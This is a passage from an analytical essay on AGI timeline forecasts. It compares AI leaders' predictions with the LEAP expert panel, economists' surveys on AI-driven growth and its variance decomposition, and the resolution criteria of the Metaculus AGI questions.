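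People who follow AI closely also disagree about this milestone when they use the same definition. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at "not so far under 50%".

The table collects these comparisons. The years in the last column account for differences in the milestones, but not yet for the panel having answered earlier.

| Forecast | Date | Nearest panel forecast | Which requires more ability? | Gap that remains |
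|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis: AGI | About 2029 | LEAP's AGI: 50% by 2057 | Hassabis's AGI, or about equal | About 25 years |
| Lifland and colleagues: TED-AI | About the end of 2027, without a slowdown | LEAP's AGI: 50% by 2057 | TED-AI | About 26 years |
| Legg: minimal AGI | 2027 | LEAP's AGI: 50% by 2057 | LEAP's AGI | At least 21 years |
| Lifland and colleagues: SAR | 2027, without a slowdown | Eight-hour software tasks: 2030 | SAR | At least 3 years |
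| Amodei: powerful AI | Likely if scaling lasts a year or two | "Rapid" scenario: 15% to 23% for 2030 | Roughly equal | Unknown in years |

Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang are missing because they said in September that AGI had arrived without defining it.

### What the panel hadn't seen

LEAP's panellists answered by 11 May 2026, before two developments in November. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days that month in which AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. The evaluation group METR also estimated that month that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The leaders' autumn statements could take some or all of this into account.

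However, the gap already existed in the spring. Hassabis called AGI very likely within five years in the same month that LEAP began its survey. The panel's figures imply a chance of about 8% over that period, and certainly less than 20%. In June he gave a range of three to five years, with a midpoint of June 2030, about 27 years before the panel's median. By October the midpoint had moved 14 months earlier, so his change of mind added only about a year to the gap.

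The panel would probably give earlier dates too if it answered again today. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October and found that superforecasters, the public and experts had all expected slower progress. Todd, who is a LEAP panellist, predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panellists predicted a lower score, but AI reached 94% by September.

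Some longer-range forecasts did much worse. Todd reports that over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium problem. That was 28 years too late, an error as large as the gap between Hassabis and the panel. The median of a large expert survey can therefore be off by decades, though an error on one task doesn't show that the 2057 date is equally wrong.

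If the panel's AGI date moved 14 months earlier, as Hassabis's did, it would still be about 2056. But someone who expects a 30-year wait may reasonably change their date by more than someone who expects a four-year wait. The middle of Hassabis's range went from 4 years away to 2.5, a cut of three-eighths. The same proportional cut would shorten the panel's wait from about 31 years to 19 and move its median to about 2046. A large shift also has a precedent, since AI researchers' date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A shift of that size would put the panel at 2044.

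Subtracting Hassabis's 2029 and the three-year allowance from the panel's date leaves a gap of 24 years if the panel moves its forecast one year earlier, 14 if it makes the same proportional cut as Hassabis, and 12 if it moves its forecast 13 years earlier. The change may be small, judging by the panel's record. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, another period of fast progress, 74% of the matched participants the Forecasting Research Institute followed changed their forecast of AI's impact by at most one level.

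Forecasters who follow the field closely have moved further. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder at mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. In August he gave a 50% chance that an SAR, a harder milestone, would arrive before 2029. By November he and his colleagues thought it would probably arrive in 2027. His date for an SAR therefore moved about a year or more earlier in three months, more than halving his expected wait.

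Applying that cut to the panel's AGI date would be a mistake, because METR's evidence is about automating AI research, while LEAP's AGI must also do the work of architects and lawyers. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a similar objection to the forecast for TED-AI. On this view, someone who already expected AI to become excellent at research before it could do everything else has no reason to move the date for everything else much earlier.

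Company leaders can also see their companies' unreleased models. A panellist who had used the same models might give an earlier date. This part of the gap would come from a difference in information, but nobody outside the companies can measure how large it is.

### How much weight an interview can bear

LEAP's panellists answered a question with written rules, while Hassabis told a journalist "two to three years". The calculations above treat his estimate as a median, but he may have meant the most likely date, or the date if things go well.

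If Hassabis thinks there is only a 30% chance of AGI by 2029, his date should be compared with the year when the panel's overall chance reaches 30%, which is about 2044 or 2045. That reduces the gap from 28 years to about 15, before allowing for LEAP's commercial conditions. If he meant a 20% chance, the gap is ten years, because the panel's overall chance reaches 20% in 2039.

The gap is only six years if we combine the 30% reading with the three-year allowance and cut the panel's wait by three-eighths. This combination is possible but doesn't fit well with what Hassabis said in April, because someone who considers AGI very likely by 2031 is unlikely to give it only a 30% chance by 2029 after becoming more optimistic.

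The leaders' forecasts may also be somewhat early. Todd found that they were the main group whose forecasts had been too optimistic, though only slightly, and suggests that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Nobody knows whether this pattern holds over longer periods. If it did, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, and the AGI he forecasts would arrive by late 2035 at the latest, more than 20 years before the panel's median.

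Legg and the AI Futures Project gave explicit probabilities for a fixed date, so their forecasts don't have the ambiguity of Hassabis's. Legg's 65% is the most useful figure from any company leader because he defined the milestone and gave a date. LEAP could ask its panel how likely minimal AGI, as Legg defines it, is to arrive before 2028.

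## Do economists disagree about the AI or about its effect on the economy?

A forecast of how much AI will add to economic growth depends on what the forecaster thinks AI will be able to do and how much they think that will change the economy. Someone who forecasts 2% growth may expect weak AI, or may expect very capable AI to have little effect. Moll and Imas are optimistic about AI's capabilities but cautious about its effect on growth, and it isn't clear how many other economists share both views.

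In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) collected published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth. Economists mostly gave figures between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points, and AI insiders between 3 and 30. If growth without AI is 2%, an economy with an extra 1.5 points grows by 41% in ten years, while one with an extra 30 points grows to 16 times its original size. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) estimates that the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts reaches nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

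Cunningham concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, insiders expect much faster AI progress than economists do, but the two groups differ less about how quickly firms adopt AI or how well it can replace human work.

Anton Korinek's work fits this view well. He co-wrote a 2023 forecast, included in Cunningham's table, that AI would add 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. But his 2024 model of an economy after AGI allows productivity to grow by more than 18% a year, as Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) note in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The two numbers are based on different assumptions about AI, so Korinek could produce both without changing his mind about economics.

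### What Acemoglu's estimate assumes

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper, one of the two productivity forecasts that the MIT Stone Center compared, shows how a low number can rest on a modest idea of AI. Acemoglu assumed that AI could do or help with about 20% of the economy's tasks, and that over ten years employers would find it profitable to automate 23% of those. That comes to 4.6% of all tasks. On these tasks AI would cut labour costs by 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so taking its share as 55%,

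0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.55 ≈ 0.7%.

This is the rise in total factor productivity over the whole decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

The 20% and the 27% describe AI of roughly GPT-4's generation. The 23% is partly about AI too, since it depends on what the systems cost to run. We can keep Acemoglu's formula and put in a stronger AI, one that can do 80% of tasks, is always cheap enough to be worth using, and saves 80% of labour costs. Productivity then rises by 0.80 × 1 × 0.80 × 0.55 ≈ 35% over the decade, or about 3% a year. That reaches the bottom of the insiders' range with no change in the economics. (The formula is an approximation that works best for small changes, and it ignores any help AI gives to research, so the 3% is very rough.)

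But economists can also reach very different estimates for much the same AI. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used estimates of what GPT-4 could do and got 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, seven to nineteen times Acemoglu's figure. Their range depends on how fast firms adopt AI and how many tasks are profitable to automate. Cunningham's conclusion therefore describes the gap between economists and insiders better than the gap between Acemoglu and Aghion.

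### A survey with the AI held fixed

Published forecasts can't show whether economists disagree about the AI or about its effect on the economy, because most authors forecast growth for only one kind of AI. Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast growth for each of three kinds of AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (company staff and policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent eight hours on the survey on average, and the economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour.

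Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- In the "slow" scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. It writes good literature reviews, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.
- In the "moderate" scenario, AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days. Driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can, and automated laboratories make rapid improvements to solar cells.
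- In the "rapid" scenario, which LEAP also used, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer and does years of research in months or days. AI agents can run a publishing company as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can do the dishes in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing while they are at it.

An ability counts only if the AI is about as reliable as human professionals and costs no more than their salary. Karger and colleagues also reminded respondents that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation or slow integration could delay its use.

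On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% probability, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Without assuming any scenario, their median forecast for American GDP growth was 2.5% a year for both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, barely above the recent rate of 2.4%. Assuming the rapid scenario, their median forecasts were 3.3% for the earlier period and 3.5% for the later one.

| Group | Average chance of "rapid" | Growth in 2045–2049, overall | If "slow" | If "moderate" | If "rapid" |
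|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Public | 18.1% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% |

Raising annual growth from 2.5% to 3.5% shortens the time an economy takes to double from 28 years to 20. Still, no group's median came near the 30% growth that some writers on transformative AI have discussed.

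Weighting each group's growth forecasts in the table by its own scenario probabilities gives about 2.6% for economists and 3.7% for AI experts. If the economists adopted the AI experts' probabilities but kept their own growth forecasts, their figure would still round to 2.6%. If they kept their own probabilities but adopted the AI experts' growth forecasts, it would rise to 3.6%. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from disagreement about what AI would do to the economy. Cunningham concluded the opposite about economists and insiders.

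### Splitting the variance

Karger and colleagues also measured disagreement between individuals, to find out how much of the spread in growth forecasts comes from different beliefs about AI capability and how much from different beliefs about its effects. They had to separate both from each forecaster's own uncertainty, as Murphy and colleagues did with LEAP's forecasts.

Each respondent gave a low, a central and a high forecast for growth, once overall and once assuming the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each set of three. They then worked out what the respondent must expect if the rapid scenario does *not* happen. If p is the respondent's probability for the rapid scenario,

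growth if not rapid = (overall growth − p × growth if rapid) / (1 − p).

Someone who expects 2.5% overall, gives the rapid scenario a 14% chance, and expects 3.3% if it happens must expect about 2.4% if it doesn't. The uncertainty around the 2.4% can be calculated the same way. For some respondents the result was negative, which is impossible, so Karger and colleagues dropped those answers, 7% of the economists' forecasts for 2030.

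Next they pooled the curves and split the total variance into variance within scenarios and variance due to the scenarios' different average growth rates. Then they divided each part into individual uncertainty and disagreement between people.

Their paper illustrates the method with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. The two roughly agree on what rapid progress would do, but A thinks it is four times as likely. So in the table below, disagreement about which scenario will happen outweighs disagreement about growth within a scenario, by 11% to 3.1%.

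| Source of variance in growth forecasts | A and B | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 65.1% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 31.1% |
| Individual uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

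In their 2030 forecasts, economists disagree far more about AI's effect on the economy than about its capability. Disagreement about effects accounts for 16.1% of the variance, and disagreement about capability for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest is each economist's own uncertainty. Without that uncertainty, about 98% of the disagreement is over effects. Karger and colleagues present this as evidence against Cunningham.

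A summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities. Only 0.3% comes from that disagreement, and the other 4.9% comes from individual forecasters' uncertainty about which scenario will happen. The correct figure makes the case against Cunningham look stronger.

### Why the share for capability is so small

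Economists disagree about AI itself, although the 0.3% could be misread as showing that they agree. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a 17% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. If Karger and colleagues had asked when AI would reach a given capability, their whole result would have been this kind of disagreement. The 0.3% is about growth, and it depends heavily on how much growth the respondents think AI can produce.

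The method compares the rapid scenario with everything slower. If d is the difference in average growth between the two, the decomposition implies that

variance from disagreement about capability = d² × (variance of p across forecasters).

If d were zero, disagreement about AI wouldn't affect this number. The published results imply that d is about one percentage point for the economists' 2030 forecasts. Given their average probability of 14% for the rapid scenario, the economists would disagree most if 14% of them were certain it would happen and the other 86% were certain it wouldn't. With d unchanged, that disagreement would account for only about 5% of the variance, far below the 16.1% for effects.

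Growth effects enter the formula as a square, so a larger d changes the result quickly. In the example with A and B, d is more than five points. For the economists' two kinds of disagreement to be equal, the rapid scenario would have to add about seven points of growth instead of one, assuming that nothing else changed. The 10 to 15% growth that Amodei considers possible is 8 to 13 points above the usual rate. Among people who accept effects of that size, it could matter a great deal whether the AI arrives. (They might also disagree more about the effects, which would pull the other way.)

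Cunningham and Karger et al. may therefore both be right about the people they studied. Cunningham's insiders think that very capable AI would transform growth, so small differences in what they expect of AI make a big difference to their growth forecasts. Most economists in the survey think that it would add about a percentage point to growth, so disagreement about AI has little effect on their forecasts. When LEAP gave a shorter version of the survey to different economists in February 2026, their median probability for the rapid scenario was 20%, up from 10%, but their median growth forecast for 2030 was still 2.5%.

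The survey also included few people like the insiders in Cunningham's table. Only 27 respondents worked in the AI industry, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have missed the most extreme views. They capped growth at 10% in the pooled curves to stop outliers from dominating the variance. The cap seems sensible for most economists, but a quarter of the AI experts gave central forecasts of 10% or more for 2045–2049 under the rapid scenario, so it shrinks the growth effects that could make capability matter.

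### What the scenarios leave open

The decomposition counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about its effects. One reason is that it combines the slow and moderate scenarios, because Karger and colleagues asked for full ranges only overall and under the rapid scenario. Economists disagreed most about the slow scenario, but the decomposition doesn't count a dispute over slow versus moderate progress as a dispute about capability.

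This probably doesn't change the result much. The economists' median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress, a gap of 0.6 points. If their probabilities follow a bell curve, a rough calculation puts the missing disagreement at less than 2% of the variance. Counting it under capability instead of effects would put capability at about 2% and effects at more than 14%.

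Timing is a more serious problem. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the "2030" growth forecasts cover the five years from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030. A system that first appears in the autumn of 2030 can't affect growth in those years. Respondents could reasonably assume that rapid progress would bring some benefits earlier, but we should expect even someone who thinks the AI would eventually transform the economy to forecast a small effect on growth in this period.

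The 2050 forecasts allow plenty of time for AI to affect the economy, but they leave twenty years of AI progress unspecified. One economist wrote that AI would reach the level of the rapid scenario by 2050, whichever scenario came true in 2030. Another thought AI would plateau at some point, and that language models would never reach that level without a fundamentally new approach. Both could assume the same scenario for 2030 and still have very different AI in mind when forecasting growth in the late 2040s. The decomposition would count any resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about AI's economic effects.

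Karger and colleagues concede that respondents may have pictured different systems under the same label. The scenarios combine research, software, creative work and robotics, so two people might differ on whether "rapid" progress includes excellent robots. They could also agree on the description but differ on how far past the threshold AI would go. Karger and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the result. In the written answers, people who departed from the descriptions usually did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

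The survey materials may also have influenced the answers. Before giving their probabilities, respondents saw average answers from an earlier panel, which could have drawn their own answers together. That can't explain why capability's share is small, since the share would have stayed near 5% even if respondents had disagreed as much as possible about the rapid scenario. The charts of past growth are more worrying, because Karger and colleagues showed them prominently and suggest that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to them. Any such pull towards 2.4% would reduce d, and with it the share of the variance that capability could explain.

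### Bottlenecks, or a weaker picture of the AI

The 3.5% forecast is for an economy that has had the rapid scenario's AI for about fifteen years. Economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

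Economists polled by the University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center made similar comments. Kenneth Judd agreed that AI should improve growth but expected slow adoption because people dislike change and loss of status. Eric Maskin voted "uncertain" about the next ten years but thought AI would most likely raise growth very substantially in the end. His comment shows that his doubt was about when AI would raise growth, not whether it would.

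Slow adoption easily explains a low growth forecast for the 2020s, but a low forecast for the late 2040s could reflect either slow or fast adoption. If AI spreads as slowly as factory electrification did, most of the gains will come after 2050. If it spreads as fast as software, much of the boom may be over by 2045, since a one-time improvement raises the growth rate only while it is spreading. One surveyed economist gave roughly this second explanation for distinguishing little between the scenarios in 2050.

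Bottlenecks could also hold growth down permanently. The economist Dietrich Vollrath, quoted in the LessWrong post *on not feeling the agi*, argues that explosive growth may "eat itself" because people want many different goods together. As AI makes some goods cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on those that are still expensive, where progress is slow.

Suppose an economy makes two goods that people always want in equal amounts, and workers can move freely between them. Output per worker rises by 50% a year for one good and 2% for the other. If both goods initially take the same amount of labor to make, total output grows by 21% in the first year. By the eleventh year, nearly all the workers are making the good with slower productivity growth, and total output grows by only 2.7%. An economist who believes in bottlenecks like this could accept all of the rapid scenario and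 still forecast 3.5% growth.

In the rapid scenario, AI does research, runs companies and clears blocked sinks, all at or below human prices, so it is hard to name the slow good that would hold back the economy. Energy, land, planning law and services that customers want from a person are possible bottlenecks, and some could last for decades. But a bottleneck in human labour is hard to defend if the scenario is taken literally.

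Some answers suggest that respondents had weaker AI in mind. Under the rapid scenario, the median economist expected business and analytical sectors such as finance and information to employ about 20% of the labour force in 2050, the same as today. This forecast is surprising for a world where AI outperforms every paralegal, bookkeeper and freelance programmer, although laws or customer preferences might protect those jobs. One respondent compared the growth effects of rapid progress to those of personal computers and the early internet.

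Cunningham (2026) describes doing something similar in a draft called *Taking AGI Literally*. He writes that after two years of work on the economics of AI, he had never really asked what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. When he did, he decided that it might happen and that "things would go bananas" if it did. This is only one person's experience, but if a specialist can work on the subject for two years without following the assumption through, survey respondents may well fail to do so in eight hours. A low growth forecast made in this way is not evidence that the respondent thinks powerful AI is unlikely or has a considered view of its effects.

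Economists could check this by deriving growth from a model instead of asking respondents to forecast it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences of modest, substantial and extreme change, and of scenarios implied by survey answers. If respondents described in detail what AI could do, economists could compare the growth such a model produces with the respondents' own growth forecasts. A large difference would mean either that respondents believed in bottlenecks missing from the model or that they hadn't worked through their own assumptions.

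In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, Tamay Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy debate what would happen to economic growth once AI automates the vast majority of the tasks people do now. Besiroglu sees a 65% chance of explosive growth, meaning growth at many times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Clancy puts the chance at 10 to 20%. Both have the same AI in mind, so their disagreement is about its effect on the economy.

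Even so, Clancy is much less sceptical than the economists in the survey. Under the rapid scenario, the median economist gave only a 10% chance to growth above 7% in 2045–2049, while Clancy gives at least a 10% chance to growth far above 7%. The comparison is loose, because his estimate isn't limited to those five years. The surveyed economists may believe in stronger bottlenecks than he does, but it seems more likely that many of them were picturing a less capable AI.

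## Do written criteria make everyone picture the same event?

Karger and colleagues gave every economist the same description of rapid AI progress, but many probably still pictured something weaker. Resolution criteria should leave less room for this, because someone must eventually use them to decide whether the event has happened. Two AGI questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus have had such criteria since 2020.

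### The two Metaculus questions

The Metaculus user Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posed the weaker question a few months before OpenAI announced GPT-3. A single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot competition;
- get at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to interpret;
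- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and after training on fewer than ten SAT papers;
- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The stricter question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened seven months later. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* keeps a copy of its criteria from March 2026. They also describe a single system, which has to:

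- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine;
- control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a 1979 Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people;
- average at least 90% on a broad test of academic and professional knowledge compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
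- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The words "single system" matter because a list of what AI has done in a year can overstate what any one system can do. AGI Society points out that the proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI disclosed in September came from an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify the result.

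Between July and October 2026, both questions were open on Metaculus. The median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the weaker question and 8 November 2030 for the stricter one, a gap of three years and two months. The middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for the weaker question and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the stricter one. By early December, the stricter question was still open and its median had moved earlier, to 15 April 2030.

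| When the crowd gave the forecast | Weaker question | Stricter question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| July to October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |
| December 2026 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |

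### Which criteria are left

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, concluded that only the Atari game remained on the weaker question's list. Blockchain News reports that he credited GPT-3 and GPT-4 with some of the other items, and *The Threshold of Weak AGI* (Smith, 2026) also mentions GPT-4.5. This is Mollick's reading, not a ruling by Metaculus. It also credits different models with different items, although a current model could presumably pass all three of the easier tests.

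On the stricter list, the knowledge test is no longer an obstacle, since leading models have scored above 90% on it for some time. The programming problems are much easier than the work people now give these models. The Turing test and the Ferrari task remain. For Turing's original imitation game, AGI Society could list only evidence from earlier GPT models, and none for Astra. For the Ferrari task, researchers are still finding out how well language models can control robots. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several models control of simulated bodies, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot to see whether the models' other strengths carried over.

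A question with four criteria resolves when a system meets the last of them:

T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄).

Once three of the criteria are met, a forecast for the question is a forecast for the fourth. If Mollick is right, the crowd's date of September 2027 is its forecast for when a general-purpose model will have learned *Montezuma's Revenge* and someone will have taken the time to demonstrate it. This may be why the date for the weaker question moved back by nine months between December 2024 and the second half of 2026, even though AI improved enormously over that period.

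The stricter date, by contrast, moved back by more than three years during 2025 and then forward by about as much, roughly as the *AI 2027* team's forecasts did over the same period. So the crowd may have been reacting more to general news about AI than to news about robots that build model cars. The considerations that users attach to the question also suggest this. In March the one with the most votes was a Chinese war over Taiwan, followed by strong American regulation. Both could affect the model Ferrari, but people would list the same considerations for AGI in general.

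Answers to another Metaculus question suggest that forecasters don't always have the written criteria in mind. The question was how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median answer in the second half of 2026 was 28. Adding that to the September 2027 date for weak AGI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the crowd's date at that time for the first general AI system. Medians can't strictly be added this way, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the stricter AGI question. Still, when people read "weak AGI", they seem to picture something more impressive than a system that reaches a certain SAT score.

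### The letter and the spirit

Forecasters who discuss these questions argue about nearly every criterion. Some point out that a judge can identify a chatbot by asking for something its maker forbids, so a system might fail the Turing test because of company policy. One trader on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, a prediction market with token stakes, thought everybody agreed that passing a long adversarial Turing test was at least necessary for AGI. Another replied that it was "a pretty useless test". Some object to requiring a robot, since a system that automated all office work would change the world without one. Some dismiss the video game as an irrelevant technicality, while others consider it the only item that tests whether a system can learn something new.

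The criteria can keep a question open long after people think the event has happened. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes the weaker question as seemingly resolved "in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 could write and DeepMind's Agent57 could play Atari games, but no single system could do both well enough. Huang's announcement in September 2026 is a more prominent case. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that it followed the release of a model with major improvements in coding and research. Those improvements don't help with the stricter question's Ferrari task, and that question stayed open.

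A system could also meet every criterion even though most people would deny that it was AGI. The Turing test and the robot task each require only one demonstration, so a developer could spend a year preparing a system for kit assembly and pass with one that couldn't fix a tap. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the case of a rigid model that can't create new capabilities for itself. Traders there gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would be unwilling to call the qualifying system AGI. The concern is reasonable, but the 76% figure is weak evidence for it because very little money is at stake.

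For the same reason, some of the 27 years between the Metaculus crowd's April 2030 and the LEAP panel's date of about 2057 must come from the difference in what they are forecasting. LEAP's AGI has to outperform most professionals in every office occupation. The Metaculus system has to pass four tests, and it might pass them even if it were a poor architect. Nobody has asked both groups both questions, so we don't know how much of the gap is disagreement.

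Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI companies, responded within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* replies that Marcus is moving the goalposts, because he now relies on ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence. Those ten tasks, which Marcus drew up with Miles Brundage, have one advantage over the Metaculus lists, which is that a single odd item can't block the result. AGI Society reports that eight successes out of ten would count as strong evidence of generality. If the weaker Metaculus question had required any three of its four tests, it would probably have resolved by now.

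### A share of the vote, or a probability?

In 2025, LEAP approached the same problem by describing scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 instead of listing tests. Panellists predicted what percentage of LEAP's members would, at that point, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts predicted 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. The institute first reported these predicted shares as the experts' probabilities for the scenarios.

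In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Bouchard (2025) objected that a share of a vote isn't a probability. If an election model predicts that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote, his chance of winning may be 70% or 90%, but it isn't 55%. Likewise, a panellist who is barely confident that 30% of colleagues will choose "slow" and one who is almost certain of it should both write 30%.

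Bouchard's other analogy was about a volcano. If you ask a sensible person what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again, they will answer close to 0% or close to 100%, however likely they think an eruption is.

It is possible to work out what a careful panellist should have written. Let p be the panellist's probability that progress will be rapid, a the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it was, and b the share that would choose it if it wasn't. The institute scores answers by squared error, which rewards giving the average expected share:

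share = p × a + (1 − p) × b, so p = (share − b) / (a − b).

If the panellist expects the panel to be unanimous and right (a = 100%, b = 0%), an answer of 23% means a probability (p) of 23%. The same answer implies a probability of about 19% if a = 80% and b = 10%, and 7.5% if the panel is more divided, with a = 60% and b = 20%. LEAP didn't ask for a or b, so nobody can recover p from the published figures.

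Panellists may not have done this calculation, or even noticed that the question called for one. One of LEAP's own forecasters, who had told Bouchard to take the 23% seriously as a probability, realised during the argument that he had misread the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. Someone certain of a split of 23% rapid, 49% moderate and 28% slow would answer 23% for "rapid" to the question as written, but 0% under his reading.

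By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The new wording can't establish which question each person answered.

The designers asked indirectly because they wanted to pay people for accuracy, and a vote in 2030 will produce a number to score against. They also wanted to separate a panellist's own views from the forecast. A panellist who will vote "rapid" whatever happens can still predict honestly how everyone else will vote. But the answer then depends partly on what the panellist thinks of the other panellists. Asking directly for p, and then for a and b, would have separated the forecast from that opinion but made the survey longer.

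### Is the slow scenario nearly AGI, or nearly here?

Bouchard's first complaint had been about the scenarios themselves. "Slow" was the least progress on offer, but besides the software jobs and literature reviews mentioned earlier, it included AI that resolves most customer complaints and makes a song as good as a major label's. Bouchard called this "either nearly AGI or AGI outright", and worried that putting it at the bottom of the scale would pull everyone's expectations upwards. (Bouchard also noted that an earlier survey by the institute got median estimates of human extinction 750,000 times apart by changing how it asked for the number.)

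Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, replied that most of the abilities in the slow scenario seemed "pretty close to what we already have in 2025". He read the text as describing AI that does some of the tasks in these jobs without replacing the people. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened, a view another commenter found crazy.

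They had all read the same text, which was written with some care and included conditions on reliability and cost. Bouchard suggests several ways readers can still interpret it differently. One reader counts a novel as written if the model produces 300 pages, and another only if people would want to read it. Some treat the examples as a complete list of what the AI can do, while others treat them as a sample from thousands of similar abilities. A system that can do only the listed things is a useful assistant, but one that can also do everything of comparable difficulty is much closer to AGI, and Bouchard seems to have had the second in mind.

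Murphy and Tereick both pointed out that "best match" also covers worse outcomes, so a panellist who expects AI to stall can still choose "slow". That answers the complaint that the question had no option for pessimists, but it also means that "slow" groups together people with very different expectations. Bouchard gives AGI by the end of 2032 less than a 1 in 1,000 chance and would presumably predict a very large vote for "slow". Someone who thinks AI reached the slow scenario in 2025 and will stay there might do the same. They would give identical answers while disagreeing about both what exists today and what will exist in 2030.

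Developments since then have strengthened Tereick's position on the cognitive half of the scenario. A model like Astra, which scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, can surely produce a decent literature review. The physical half is less clear. In the slow scenario, robots load dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030, but Bouchard noted that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032.

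### Narrow tests or broad judgment

A test such as the Ferrari kit is easy to check, but the person who chose it in 2020 was guessing that a machine would pass it only once it was generally capable. Such guesses go out of date, as when AI did well on the SAT long before anyone had shown a general model mastering *Montezuma's Revenge*. Rewriting the criteria later would be unfair to people who had already forecast under the old ones.

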